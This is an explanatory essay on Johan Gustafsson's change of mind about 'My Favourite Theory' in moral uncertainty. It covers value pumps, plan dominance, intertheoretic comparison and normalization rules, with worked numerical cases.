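# Gustafsson's "Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory": why a defender of following one's most credible moral theory gave it up

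## My Favourite Theory and the case made for it in 2014

My Favourite Theory is the rule that a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should follow the one she finds most credible. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman gave the rule its main defence in their 2014 paper, *In Defence of My Favourite Theory*. Gustafsson rejected it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) because it can lead a person who expects to learn more about morality to a plan that is worse in expectation according to every theory she takes seriously.

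### The rule and its rival

Moral uncertainty means having some belief in more than one moral theory. It differs from uncertainty about ordinary facts, since a doctor could know exactly what a drug will do and still be unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts for as much as a human's. Philosophers describe this uncertainty with credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. A person might have credence 0.6 in utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and 0.4 in a Kantian theory on which some acts are wrong however much good they do.

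Being unsure which of the two theories is true becomes a problem only when they recommend different acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, seventeenth-century Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Some philosophers today, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, argue that a person's moral beliefs make no difference to what she ought to do. Gustafsson and Torpman disagree, and ask which choices are morally conscientious, meaning acceptable given the agent's moral uncertainty, whichever theory is in fact true.

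Gustafsson states the rule that an option is a morally conscientious choice in a situation if and only if some moral theory permits it and the agent does not have more credence in any other theory. Edward Gracely proposed the idea in 1996, and Ted Lockhart named it in 2000, though he did not mean the name as a compliment. The rule matches the common habit of calling oneself a Kantian, libertarian or utilitarian and trying to live by the theory one likes best. It also needs very little information. The agent has to know which theory she finds most credible and what it permits, but not how much more credible it is than the others or how bad her act would be if one of them were true.

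Its main rival uses all of that. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which Gustafsson calls the Principle of Maximizing Expected Moral Value, is the rule of choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted average moral value. If the agent has credences p1, p2, …, pn in theories T1, T2, …, Tn, and Vi(A) is the value of option A according to theory Ti, then the expected choiceworthiness of A is

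p1·V1(A) + p2·V2(A) + … + pn·Vn(A).

This applies the standard treatment of risk to morality. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue for doing so with the example of Sophie, who is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a matter of fact, or about what it takes to be a person, which is a moral question. They contend that it would be bizarre if she had to find that out before she could know how to decide.

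### Different stakes

The two rules come apart in what Gustafsson calls Case One. An agent has credence in only two theories, 1/2 + ε in T1 and 1/2 − ε in T2, where ε is positive and smaller than 1/4. On both theories the right option is the one with the most value. She can go up or go down:

| Option | Value on T1 (credence 1/2 + ε) | Value on T2 (credence 1/2 − ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
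| Down | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory prescribes going up, since she has slightly more credence in T1 and up is better than down on T1. On the expectational rule, going up has a value of (1/2 + ε)·5 + (1/2 − ε)·1 = 3 + 4ε, and going down has a value of 4. Since ε is below 1/4, this rule prescribes going down. Going up gains one unit if T1 is true but loses three if T2 is true, and the slightly higher credence in T1 is not enough to offset the larger loss.

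This is the different-stakes objection, the standard complaint against My Favourite Theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an agent who has 49 per cent credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and who can benefit a human being very slightly by doing those animals massive harm. If her favourite theory requires the act, so does My Favourite Theory. In a case from MacAskill and Ord, the sensible choice seems to be one that no theory ranks first. Susan, a doctor, has a single vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. Giving it all to Anne yields 50 units of welfare for Anne and none for Charlotte, giving it all to Charlotte yields 100 for Charlotte and none for Anne, and splitting it yields 49 for each. Susan is evenly divided between counting chimpanzee welfare in full and not counting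 it at all. Splitting the drug is then worth 98 on the first view and 49 on the second, an average of 73.5, while giving it all to either patient averages 50. But splitting is slightly wrong on both views, so My Favourite Theory rules it out, however Susan divides her credence between them.

All of this arithmetic adds together values taken from different theories, and that is where Gustafsson and Torpman attack it. In Case One each theory measures value on an interval scale, as Celsius measures temperature. Such a scale fixes how large one difference is relative to another within the same theory, but its zero and its unit are free. Nothing in T2 changes, therefore, if someone divides all its numbers by four, so that up is worth 0.25 and down is worth 1. The recommendation of the expectational rule does change. Let k be the exchange rate, the number of T1 units that equal one of T2's original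 units. Going up beats going down exactly when

(1/2 + ε)·1 > (1/2 − ε)·3k.

Adding up the numbers in the table as they stand assumes that k = 1. At that rate, the condition requires ε to exceed 1/4, and up loses. At k = 1/4, the condition holds for every positive ε, and up wins. Anyone who claims that the stakes are higher on T2 is already assuming a value for k.

Moral theories typically include no rate for converting their units into those of other theories, and Gustafsson and Torpman reviewed the proposals for supplying one and found them all arbitrary. Gustafsson uses total and average utilitarianism as an example. The obvious rate equates one unit of total well-being with one unit of average well-being. But in a world of eight billion people, an act that gives one person eight more units raises the total by eight and the average by a billionth. At that rate, average utilitarianism would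 hardly ever affect a decision, and any other rate looks arbitrary and even less plausible. People exchange national currencies without a master currency, so he does not object that theories lack a common master scale. But a market sets currency rates, and it is not obvious what could set the rates between moral theories.

If this is right, the different-stakes objection cannot be formulated, and the rival rule lacks the comparisons it needs for its calculations. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reject My Favourite Theory but allow that a sceptic about comparisons could count it a virtue that the theory needs none. This scepticism is easier to defend for utilitarianism and Kantianism than for Susan's two views, which agree completely about what Anne's welfare is worth and differ only over Charlotte's. A defender of the 2014 position has to maintain that even this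 agreement does not fix a rate for comparing the two views.

### Consistency without comparison

The positive argument of the 2014 paper is that My Favourite Theory lets an agent choose consistently over time without comparing value across theories, while its closest relative, My Favourite Option, does not. Avoiding these comparisons is no great advantage if the resulting choices are incoherent. My Favourite Option is the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right, summing credence over all theories. It also avoids comparing value across theories, and it looks less wasteful because the less credible theories still count.

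Gustafsson and Torpman show that My Favourite Option falls to a value pump: a series of choices, each of which the rule approves, that ends in an outcome worse than one the agent gave up earlier according to every theory she has credence in. Take three theories with credence 1/3 each and three options, plus a slightly worsened copy of the first, where δ is a small positive number:

| Option | T1 | T2 | T3 |
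|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| a2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a1, worsened | 2 − δ | 0 − δ | 1 − δ |

The agent starts with a1, and a trader offers to swap it for a2. Since a2 is better on T2 and T3, swapping has a 2/3 chance of being right, and she swaps. The trader then offers a3 for a2. Since a3 is better on T1 and T2, the chance is again 2/3, and she swaps. Finally, the trader offers the worsened a1 for a3. Even the worsened a1 is better than a3 on T1 and T3, so she accepts, and she ends up with something worse than what she started with on all three theories. The argument uses only the order of the numbers within each column, so it does not compare value across theories.

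An obvious defence is that the agent should look ahead. If she knows that three offers are coming, she can foresee that once she holds a3 she will take the worsened a1. The second offer is then a choice between keeping a2 and ending with the worsened a1. T2 and T3 favour a2, so she keeps it and avoids the loss. But MacAskill and Ord, who press a similar pump against My Favourite Option, note that foresight helps only in simple cases, as Włodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000. Suppose the trader repeats any offer she refuses, for three rounds in all, and she reasons backwards from the last round. If she has swapped twice by then, she holds a3 and will take the worsened a1. If she has swapped once, she holds a2 and will take a3. If she has refused twice, she holds a1 and will take a2. So if she holds a2 in the second round, she will end with the worsened a1 if she swaps and a3 if she refuses, and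 her rule favours the worsened a1. If she still holds a1 in the second round, she will end with a3 if she swaps and a2 if she refuses, and her rule favours a3. In the first round, therefore, she is choosing between ending with the worsened a1 if she swaps and a3 if she refuses. She swaps, foreseeing that she will end with the worsened a1, although three refusals would have left her with a1.

My Favourite Theory avoids the value pump because the agent follows a single theory throughout. If she has slightly more credence in T3 than in any of the others, she trades a1 for a2, which is best according to T3, and refuses every later trade. If her favourite theory is itself open to value pumps, she will be too, but Gustafsson attributes that fault to the moral theory she favours.

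When the agent's credences in her favourite theories are exactly equal, the plain rule permits whatever any of those theories permits, so it would allow all three swaps in the pump. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, John is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view, and the plain rule lets him try to sabotage abortion clinics on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. The final version of the rule in the 2014 paper deals with this by letting the agent act only on a tied theory that she has violated no more recently than any of the others. In the pump, taking a2 violates T1, and taking a3 then violates T3. That leaves only T2, on which a3 is better than the worsened a1, so she stops trading.

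The rule needed a further clause to handle ties between options. Suppose an agent has 60 per cent credence in a theory that permits both A and B, and 40 per cent in a theory that permits only A. The plain rule allows either option, although only B risks wrongdoing. The final version excludes an option if some theory requires an alternative in its place and no theory at least as credible requires the reverse. In practice, when the favourite theory is indifferent, the agent follows the second favourite, and if that is also indifferent, the third. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord report that these revisions answered criticisms they had made in discussion and in unpublished work, and they observe that the rule is no longer simple. The revisions do not affect the 2022 argument, whose cases contain no ties.

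### How to count theories

Because My Favourite Theory follows whichever theory has the most credence, its recommendations depend on how one divides moral views into theories. Suppose an agent has credence 0.02 in utilitarianism and spreads the other 0.98 evenly over 100 versions of Kantianism, giving each 0.0098. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and she must act on it, although she is 98 per cent sure that some form of Kantianism is true. If the hundred versions count as one theory, she must act on Kantianism instead. MacAskill and Ord point out that merely learning of a subtle distinction can change which theory is someone's favourite. For example, someone might have 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a rival. If she discovers that her utilitarianism was really two theories, at 30 per cent each, the rival becomes her favourite.

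Gustafsson and Torpman answer with a fine-grained principle of individuation. An agent should regard two moral theories as versions of the same theory if and only if she is certain that she will never face a situation where they prescribe different things. If the hundred Kantianisms differ only over choices she is certain she will never face, they count as one theory, and she acts as a Kantian. If they might some day prescribe different things to her, they count as a hundred. This removes the arbitrariness because the count depends on practical differences that the agent thinks possible.

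The fine-grained principle also makes each theory's share of credence very small, because hardly anyone can be certain that two theories will never disagree. William MacAskill based a counter-example on this, and MacAskill and Ord added numbers to it. Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, unequally distributed, and a slightly smaller one, equally distributed. She has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism. The rest goes to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but she does not know exactly how much more, so her credence is split among 98 versions at 1 per cent each. All 98 favour the equal distribution, but the principle counts them as separate theories because they disagree in some very rare cases. Utilitarianism is therefore her most credible theory, and My Favourite Theory requires her to choose the unequal distribution, which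 she is 98 per cent sure is wrong.

Gustafsson replies to this objection in a footnote to the same paper in which he gives up My Favourite Theory. He considers two possible grounds for it. One may be that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, but that is My Favourite Option, which is vulnerable to the value pump. The other may be that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. In that case there is a favoured way of individuating theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it in place of the fine-grained principle.

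A critic could retreat to the weaker claim that nobody should act on a theory in which she has only minuscule credence. Gustafsson regards this as a diluted form of My Favourite Option. He compares it to replacing majority rule with supermajority rule in an election, which makes voting cycles rarer but still possible. One can build a similar cycle for any credence threshold short of certainty. With 100 equally credible theories and 100 options, for example, the theories' rankings can be rotated so that each swap is an improvement according to 99 of the theories, yet the last swap leaves the agent with a worse version of the option she started with. Gustafsson is also unpersuaded by the objection that My Favourite Theory is biased against theories with an arbitrary element, such as the exact weighting in prioritarianism. He thinks the bias may be deserved, because arbitrariness is a drawback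 in a moral theory.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, answering an earlier, unpublished version of this reply, deny that their objection depends on a general ban on almost certain wrongdoing. They could hardly endorse such a ban, since maximizing expected choiceworthiness can favour an option that is almost certainly wrong when the alternative carries a small risk of something terrible. But they set comparisons of stakes aside when they describe Tracy's case, and without those comparisons it is hard to see what supports their intuition except the high total credence on one side. Their objection is stronger against Christian Tarsney's coarse-grained variant of the rule, in which the agent pools theories whose values she can compare and follows the most credible pool. Pooling would avoid the objection if the versions of prioritarianism were comparable with one another, but if they are not, Tracy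 must again follow utilitarianism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gustafsson's change of mind but still includes an objection to My Favourite Theory based on small shares of credence. An agent's favourite theory may have less than 1 per cent of her credence, and it seems implausible that so little should determine everything she does. The objection seems right, and the footnote does not weaken it. But Gustafsson shows that a rule that builds in this intuition without comparing anything across theories is open to the value pump again.

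Gustafsson and Torpman argued in 2014 that an agent who follows My Favourite Theory chooses consistently and avoids the money pump, but only while her credences in moral theories do not change. Their argument depends on a single theory's ranking guiding every choice. If a new argument can make T1 her favourite for one decision and T2 her favourite for another, she chooses by two different rankings, and the 2014 argument does not guarantee that those choices will be consistent with each other.

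## The 2022 argument: planning while expecting to learn

In 2022 Gustafsson constructed a case in which the agent's favourite theory depends on what she is about to learn. She starts with credence 1/2 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. She knows from reliable sources that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, and she thinks it equally likely to support either. Reading the paper will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 1/2 + ε and lower her credence in the other to 1/2 − ε, where ε is again positive and smaller than 1/4.

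### Case Two

She will face choice a if the paper supports T1 and choice b if it supports T2.

| Choice | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (paper supports T1) | Up | 5 | 1 |
| a (paper supports T1) | Down | 4 | 4 |
| b (paper supports T2) | Up | 1 | 5 |
| b (paper supports T2) | Down | 4 | 4 |

Choice a is Case One again, and choice b is Case One with the theories swapped. My Favourite Theory therefore prescribes going up at both.

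How well should she expect this to go, before she reads the paper, if T1 is in fact true? That depends on how likely the paper is to support T1 given that T1 is true. The answer is not 1/2. She treats the new argument as evidence, so she must think that an argument for T1 is likelier to turn up if T1 is true than if it is false. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(paper supports T1, given T1) = P(T1, given paper supports T1) · P(paper supports T1) / P(T1) = (1/2 + ε) · (1/2) / (1/2) = 1/2 + ε.

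So if T1 is true, she reaches choice a with probability 1/2 + ε and gets 5, and she reaches choice b with probability 1/2 − ε and gets 1. Her expectation from going up at both is

(1/2 + ε)·5 + (1/2 − ε)·1 = 3 + 4ε.

Going down at both gives her 4 whatever happens, which is more than 3 + 4ε because ε is less than 1/4. The numbers for T2 mirror those for T1, so the result is the same if T2 is true.

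Suppose ε is 0.1, and picture 100 equally likely cases. T1 is true in 50 of them, and the paper supports T1 in 30 of those and T2 in the other 20. In those 50 cases, measured on T1's scale, going up at both choices yields 5 thirty times and 1 twenty times, an average of 3.4, while going down yields 4 every time. Going up is worse on average because a 60 per cent chance of gaining one unit at a does not make up for a 40 per cent chance of losing three at b.

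This is close to the different-stakes objection, but it needs no exchange rate, because the gain and the loss are on the same scale. If all of T2's numbers are divided by four, going up at both is worth 0.85 on T2 and going down at both is worth 1, so going up is still worse.

### Plan dominance

Gustafsson turns this into an argument about plans. A plan specifies what to choose at each choice point that the agent can reach while keeping to it. It is available if she can follow it intentionally, which means that at each point along the way she would have the intention of carrying out the rest. Its theory-conditional expectation is its expected moral value on the assumption that one given theory is true. With ε at 0.1, the four plans in Case Two compare as follows:

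| Plan | Expectation if T1 is true | Expectation if T2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Up at a, up at b | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Up at a, down at b | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Down at a, up at b | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Down at a, down at b | 4 | 4 |

Gustafsson relies on the Weak Principle of Theory-Conditional Plan Dominance, or plan dominance for short. Under this principle, an agent does not follow a plan from a situation if another plan available there has a greater expectation conditional on each theory in which she has positive credence. A stronger version would also exclude a plan that is worse on some theory and better on none. Gustafsson finds that version plausible too, but he does not need it. In Case Two, the weak principle excludes only the plan of going up at both choices.

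The argument then runs:

1. Anyone who follows My Favourite Theory in Case Two goes up at both choices.
2. Going down at both choices is an available plan.
3. Going down at both has the greater expectation conditional on each theory the agent has credence in.
4. An adequate approach to moral uncertainty does not require an agent to violate plan dominance.
5. So My Favourite Theory is not an adequate approach to moral uncertainty.

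The support for the fourth premise is that the agent is morally uncertain only about which column of the table is right. She knows how the plans compare within each column, so she knows that going up at both has a worse moral expectation than going down at both, even though she does not know which theory is true.

The 2014 defence does not help here, because the agent follows T1's ranking at a and T2's at b. Tarsney's coarse-grained variant fails in the same way if the values of T1 and T2 are not comparable, since each theory then forms its own pool.

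Gustafsson has made a parallel argument about prioritarianism, in which people take the place of theories. Ex-ante prioritarianism works out each person's expected well-being and gives extra weight to those whose expectation is low. In a single choice, it never selects an option that gives everyone a lower expectation than some alternative, but over a sequence of choices it can. Suppose a coin toss settles which of Alice and Bob could get the larger share, and the choice is then between giving them 100 units of well-being each and giving that person 160 and the other 50. If the weighting takes the square root of well-being, the equal outcome scores 20 and the unequal one about 19.7, so the view selects equality however the coin lands. But before the toss, a plan to choose the unequal outcome either way gives each of them an expectation of 105 rather than 100. The view therefore violates a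 sequential ex-ante Pareto principle, which rules out a plan if another feasible plan gives everyone a higher expectation. Prioritarians can at least give a moral reason for each choice, since the unequal outcome would leave a real person with 50. Defenders of My Favourite Theory can cite only a slight lead in credence to justify a plan that is worse according to every theory.

He also uses the parallel argument to answer an objection that applies to the second premise here. The objection is that going down at both choices may not be open to the agent, because she knows she will go up at both. He replies that only the rule she follows stops her from going down at both, and the argument is meant to assess that rule. Forming an intention that one expects not to carry out may be irrational, but it is still possible.

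### Sticking to the original plan

A defender might accept plan dominance but change how the agent applies her rule. Under resolute choice, she picks a plan at some privileged starting point and keeps to it, even if it no longer looks best when she acts. If she applies My Favourite Theory to whole plans before reading the paper, T1 selects going up only at a, which is worth 4.6 on T1, and T2 selects going up only at b. Neither theory permits going up at both, so a resolute version of My Favourite Theory forbids the plan that the ordinary version requires.

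Gustafsson objects that such an agent has to ignore moral evidence. If she adopted T1's plan, she must go down at b, even though she now has more credence in T2 and up is better on T2. The problem gets worse as more time passes and more evidence comes in between the plan and the act. Someone who slightly favoured T1 at twenty would still have to act on T1 at sixty, even if she had come to think it almost certainly false. The resolute version recovers the consistency promised in 2014 by having one theory guide every choice, whatever evidence comes later.

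His other objection is that nothing singles out the starting point. Someone who has read the paper has no obvious reason to follow an expectation calculated before it came out, and where a decision tree begins depends partly on how one draws it. Plan dominance avoids this problem because it compares plans from the agent's present situation, using her present credences, so she never has to defer to an earlier self.

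### How likely the news is if a theory is true

The third premise depends on using conditional probabilities. Someone might object that the paper is already written, and that supposing T1 to be true does not change its contents. Imaging, a method of calculation that Gustafsson takes from David Lewis, accommodates this objection. To image on T1, the agent moves her credence in each possible world where T1 is false to the closest world where T1 is true. Her credences about the news don't change, so the probability that the paper supports T1 remains 1/2.

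Imaging does not rescue My Favourite Theory in Case Two. After imaging on either theory, the expectation of going up at both choices falls from 3.4 to (1/2)·5 + (1/2)·1 = 3, while going down at both is still worth 4. But a critic who insists on imaging would have to restate plan dominance in terms of imaged expectations, and Gustafsson argues that the restated principle is implausible.

His example is Case Three, where he grants for the sake of argument that the theories' values are comparable. The agent again starts with credence 1/2 in each theory, but the news now raises her credence in the theory it supports to 3/4. At either choice, going up is worth 5 on the supported theory and 1 on the other, while going down is worth 2 on the supported theory and 6 on the other. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness prescribes going up each time, since (3/4)·5 + (1/4)·1 = 4 and (3/4)·2 + (1/4)·6 =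 3. The two ways of calculating disagree about the resulting plans:

| Plan in Case Three | Conditional expectation, on either theory | Imaged expectation, on either theory |
|---|---|---|
| Up at both choices | 4 | 3 |
| Down at both choices | 3 | 4 |

The imaged principle would therefore condemn the expectational rule even when the comparisons it needs are available. The conditional principle does not.

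A committed opponent of the expectational rule could dismiss this, but the 2014 paper objected to the rule's reliance on comparisons, and Case Three assumes those comparisons can be made. Conditional probabilities also have support that does not depend on the expectational rule. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* (2020), Podgorski imagines that an honest angel who understands good and bad perfectly brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. The box holds one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. On theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2, and on theory B the values are reversed. Heloise is evenly divided between the theories, so she thinks each creature equally likely. If she uses those even chances, opening the box has an expected value of −1/2 on both theories. But the box must hold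 an azzip if A is true and a buzzip if B is true, so the conditional expectation of opening it is +1 on both. Podgorski thinks it obvious that she ought to open the box, which only the conditional calculation supports.

### When the stakes do not depend on the news

Case Two is still odd because a philosophical argument determines which options the agent will later have, and it is hard to see why it would. Some links between moral theories and ordinary facts are easy to find. In another of Podgorski's examples, someone knows that her wise friend Ulrikke volunteers every Saturday for the worthiest cause, so her guess about where Ulrikke will be depends on her credences in moral theories. But Case Two requires the agent's whole set of options to vary with the outcome of a debate. Gustafsson concedes that this may seem unrealistic, and Case Four removes this feature.

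The agent again starts evenly divided between T1 and T2 and learns which theory the paper supports, which raises her credence in that theory to 1/2 + ε, with ε now below 1/3. Then a random event with even odds, unconnected with the paper, determines whether going up is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2, or 1 on T1 and 7 on T2. Going down is always worth 6 on both. For example, she might be a trustee who can always fund a project that both theories rate highly. She will also receive one specialised proposal that is slightly better on one theory and terrible on the other, and chance determines which theory it favours.

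My Favourite Theory gives these prescriptions:

| | Up is worth 7 on T1, 1 on T2 | Up is worth 1 on T1, 7 on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper supports T1 | Up | Down |
| Paper supports T2 | Down | Up |

If T1 is true, the paper supports T1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and the agent then gets 7 or 6 with equal chances. With probability 1/2 − ε it supports T2, and she gets 6 or 1. Her expectation is

(1/2 + ε)·6.5 + (1/2 − ε)·3.5 = 5 + 3ε,

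and it is the same if T2 is true. Always going down gives her 6, which is more whenever ε is below 1/3. With ε at 0.1, the figures are 5.3 and 6. The only remaining link between the moral theories and the facts is that a true theory is likelier to receive support from a new argument, and anyone who takes moral arguments to be evidence already accepts that.

### What a defender can still say

My Favourite Theory does not lead to a certain loss in any of these cases. If ε is 0.1 in Case Two, the agent has a 60 per cent chance of ending with 5 whichever theory is true, and 5 is more than she would have got by going down. The value pump against My Favourite Option leaves the agent worse off for certain, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an even worse kind of sequential failure. A defender might therefore say that an adequate approach has to avoid certain losses, but that plan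 dominance is too strong a requirement.

A small addition to Case Two makes the loss certain. Suppose that before the paper arrives, the agent can bind herself to going down, losing half a unit on each theory's own scale. She foresees that if she does not bind herself, she will go up at both choices, which is worth 3.4 on either theory. Binding herself is worth 3.5 on either theory, so My Favourite Theory prescribes it as the better option on both. She ends up with 3.5 whatever the paper contains and whichever theory is true. If she had gone down without binding herself, she would have had 4. The defender's possible reply, that she was never going to go down without binding herself, repeats the complaint about availability.

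A more radical reply would deny that plans can be criticized in this way at all. When the agent is at a, she has most credence in T1, going up is best on T1, and she can no longer reach b. Each choice is right by her own view when she makes it, and in Case Two she never chooses the whole plan. Gustafsson answers the last point by adding an earlier choice between two decision trees, each just like Case Two. The agent then has a decision to make at the start, and every plan of going up at the later choices is still worse on both theories than its counterpart of going down.

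A defender who gives the radical answer also gives up most of the 2014 case for My Favourite Theory. If a series of individually approved choices cannot count against a rule, the pump does not count against My Favourite Option, and My Favourite Theory loses its main advantage over that rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the 2022 argument among the difficulties for My Favourite Theory and offers no reply to it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), cite Gustafsson's paper but defend a different rule, which also avoids comparing value across theories. They imagine that each theory has a representative, and that a lottery picks which representative decides. Each representative's chance of being picked equals the agent's credence in the theory, and the representatives can make deals before the draw. The paper counts as an option any plan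 the agent can decide on at the time.

Before the paper arrives in Case Two, with ε at 0.1, an even draw between T1's best plan and T2's best plan has an expected value of 3.7 for each theory's representative. Agreeing to go down at both choices is worth 4 to each, so the rule favours that plan, which My Favourite Theory misses. Once the agent is at a, however, T1's representative has a 60 per cent chance of deciding. The draw is now worth 4.6 to her and a deal to go down only 4, so she refuses the deal. One version of the rule then prescribes the option most likely to win the draw, which is going up, and the same happens at b. That version of Kaczmarek and colleagues' rule keeps the agent from the worse plan only if she makes the deal in advance and honours it after the news, which requires resolute choice.

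## Why other rules that avoid comparing theories fail too

An agent who follows My Favourite Theory consults only one theory at a time. Gustafsson tests four rules that instead give every theory some weight, without comparing value across theories, and they do no better in Case Two. All four prescribe going up at both choices, the plan that plan dominance excludes.

### Four rules in Case Two

My Favourite Option is the simplest of these rules. At choice a, going up has a 1/2 + ε chance of being right and going down has a 1/2 − ε chance, so the agent goes up. When there are only two theories and they disagree, this rule always picks the same option as My Favourite Theory.

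The Borda Rule adapts a voting method. An option's score on a theory is the number of available options that are worse on that theory minus the number that are better. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in the theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. At a, going up scores 1 on T1 and −1 on T2, so its total is

(1/2 + ε)·1 + (1/2 − ε)·(−1) = 2ε,

and the total for going down is −2ε.

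Range normalization, a variation on a principle of Lockhart's, rescales each theory's values so that the best available option is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. The agent then maximizes expected value on the new scales. Going up at a is worth 1 on T1 and 0 on T2, so its expected value is 1/2 + ε, compared with 1/2 − ε for going down.

Variance normalization instead equalizes the theories' variances, where the variance is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. With two options, the variance is the square of half the difference between their values, so equalizing the variances also equalizes the differences, and the result is the same as under range normalization.

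These rules do have some merit. Suppose Susan can split a drug between Anne, a human, and a chimpanzee. Under range normalization, splitting the drug is worth 0.96 on one view and 0.98 on the other, while giving all of it to either patient averages 0.5 across the two views. Susan can therefore hedge without assuming that Anne's welfare matters equally on both views. The Borda Rule is less helpful here because all three options get a total score of zero.

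But choice b mirrors choice a, so all four rules prescribe going up there too. They also fail in Case Four, where chance determines the stakes. The two normalization rules fail because they set a new exchange rate at every choice. At a, they equate one unit on T1 with three on T2, and at b they equate three units on T1 with one on T2. So at a the agent accepts a loss of three units on T2 to gain one on T1, and at b she makes the opposite trade.

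The objection to the Borda Rule is narrower than it may seem. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord match the rule to the information the theories provide, and they discuss the Borda Rule for theories that only rank options. Such theories give no expected values, so plan dominance, as Gustafsson states it, does not apply to them.

### Scoring against more options

A defender could have the agent score her options against a wider set than the two in front of her, but if that set contains every possible option, most Borda scores are infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Range normalization needs a best and a worst option, but total utilitarianism has no best option, because any total of happiness could be greater. The variance of such a theory is also undefined.

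MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this problem by assigning probability weights to the possible options, which can make the variance finite even for an unbounded theory. The weights also keep the variance from depending on how finely the options are described. If one option is worth 0 and another is worth 1, their variance is 1/4. Redescribing the better option as two more specific ones, each worth 1, lowers the variance to 2/9, although nothing of moral importance has changed. If the two new options split the original's weight, the variance stays at 1/4.

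It is less clear where the weights should come from. Gustafsson argues that if they are the agent's current credences about which options she will have or choose, she is in effect back to scoring against her available options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest using the agent's fundamental prior, meaning her credences before she takes any evidence into account. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what is conscientious now should depend on priors she had in the past. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that the three give no motivation or justification for the measure and include it because their theory needs it. A defender could reply to Gustafsson that a fundamental prior is a standard the agent still holds for weighing evidence, but this would not answer Pivato's complaint.

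Neither complaint is that the rule leads to a worse plan. If the weights never change, neither does the normalization. It then acts as a constant exchange rate, and no constant rate favours going up at both choices in Case Two. In this form, variance normalization supplies the comparisons that maximizing expected choiceworthiness needs, so its critics have to argue that the rate is arbitrary.

Gustafsson objects that, even with weights, the version that uses only available options can change its prescription when one option is duplicated. Suppose an agent has credence 0.51 in T1 and 0.49 in T2. Option A is worth 1 on T1 and 0 on T2, option B is worth 0 on T1 and 1 on T2, and a third option is worth 0 on both. Variance normalization selects A. If we add a fourth option exactly as good as A on both theories, the variance on T1 rises from 2/9 to 1/4 and the variance on T2 falls from 2/9 to 3/16.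 T2's values then count for more after rescaling, and the rule selects B. Giving all the options equal prior weights makes no difference.

### Options that are no longer open

To avoid infinity, the agent could score her options against all the plans available at the start. With ε at 0.1, T1 ranks going up only at a first, then going down at both, going up at both, and going up only at b, which gives them Borda scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3. T2 swaps the first and last plans in this ranking. Before the paper arrives, going down at both therefore totals 1, going up at both totals −1, and the other two plans total 0. Range normalization also selects going down at both, with an expected value of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for each plan that goes up once.

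Both rules now pass Case Two, at least if the agent keeps to her starting credences. If she rescores the same plans after reading the paper, a larger shift in her credences can bring the problem back. With ε at 0.2, the plan of going up only at a then totals 1.2 and the plan of going down at both still totals 1, so the Borda Rule again prescribes going up.

Gustafsson objects that the repaired rules violate Decision-Tree Separability, a principle he takes from Edward McClennen. Under this principle, whether an option is a morally conscientious choice in a situation does not depend on options that are no longer feasible there. An agent at choice a has the same credences and the same two options as an agent in Case One. Yet the repaired rules prescribe going down at a and up in Case One, only because the agent at a might have reached b instead.

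Gustafsson finds it implausible that options a person can no longer reach should matter to what she does now. As with resolute choice, he also sees nothing special about the start of the tree. Someone who thinks that promises or past wrongs affect what is right might be less sure that the past can be set aside. To avoid this complication, Gustafsson supposes that both T1 and T2 are forms of consequentialism, on which only outcomes matter, and that the agent is certain that some form of consequentialism is true.

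### The general argument

From these failures Gustafsson moves to a claim about every rule that avoids comparing value across theories:

1. Without such comparisons, Case One contains only two options, two theories that rank them in opposite orders, and slightly more credence in one theory than in the other.
2. A conscientious person in that position follows the more credible theory and goes up.
3. By Decision-Tree Separability, she also goes up at a in Case Two.
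4. By symmetry, she goes up at b.
5. Going up at both choices violates plan dominance.

The description of Case One is complete, even though the table gives values of 5 and 4 on T1 and of 1 and 4 on T2, because the zero and the unit of an interval scale are arbitrary. Subtracting 4 from T1's values turns them into 1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from T2's values and dividing by 3 turns them into 0 and 1. An interval scale contains only the order of the options and the ratios between differences in their values. With only two options, there is only one difference and so no ratio to add to the order.

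The agent can get more information by looking beyond the two options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that a choice can matter more than a typical choice on one theory and less on another. An agent could go down in Case One because the choice matters far more than usual on T2 and far less than usual on T1. But she would first have to settle what a typical choice is, which brings back the problem of weighting all possible options. Her answer would also give her an exchange rate between the theories.

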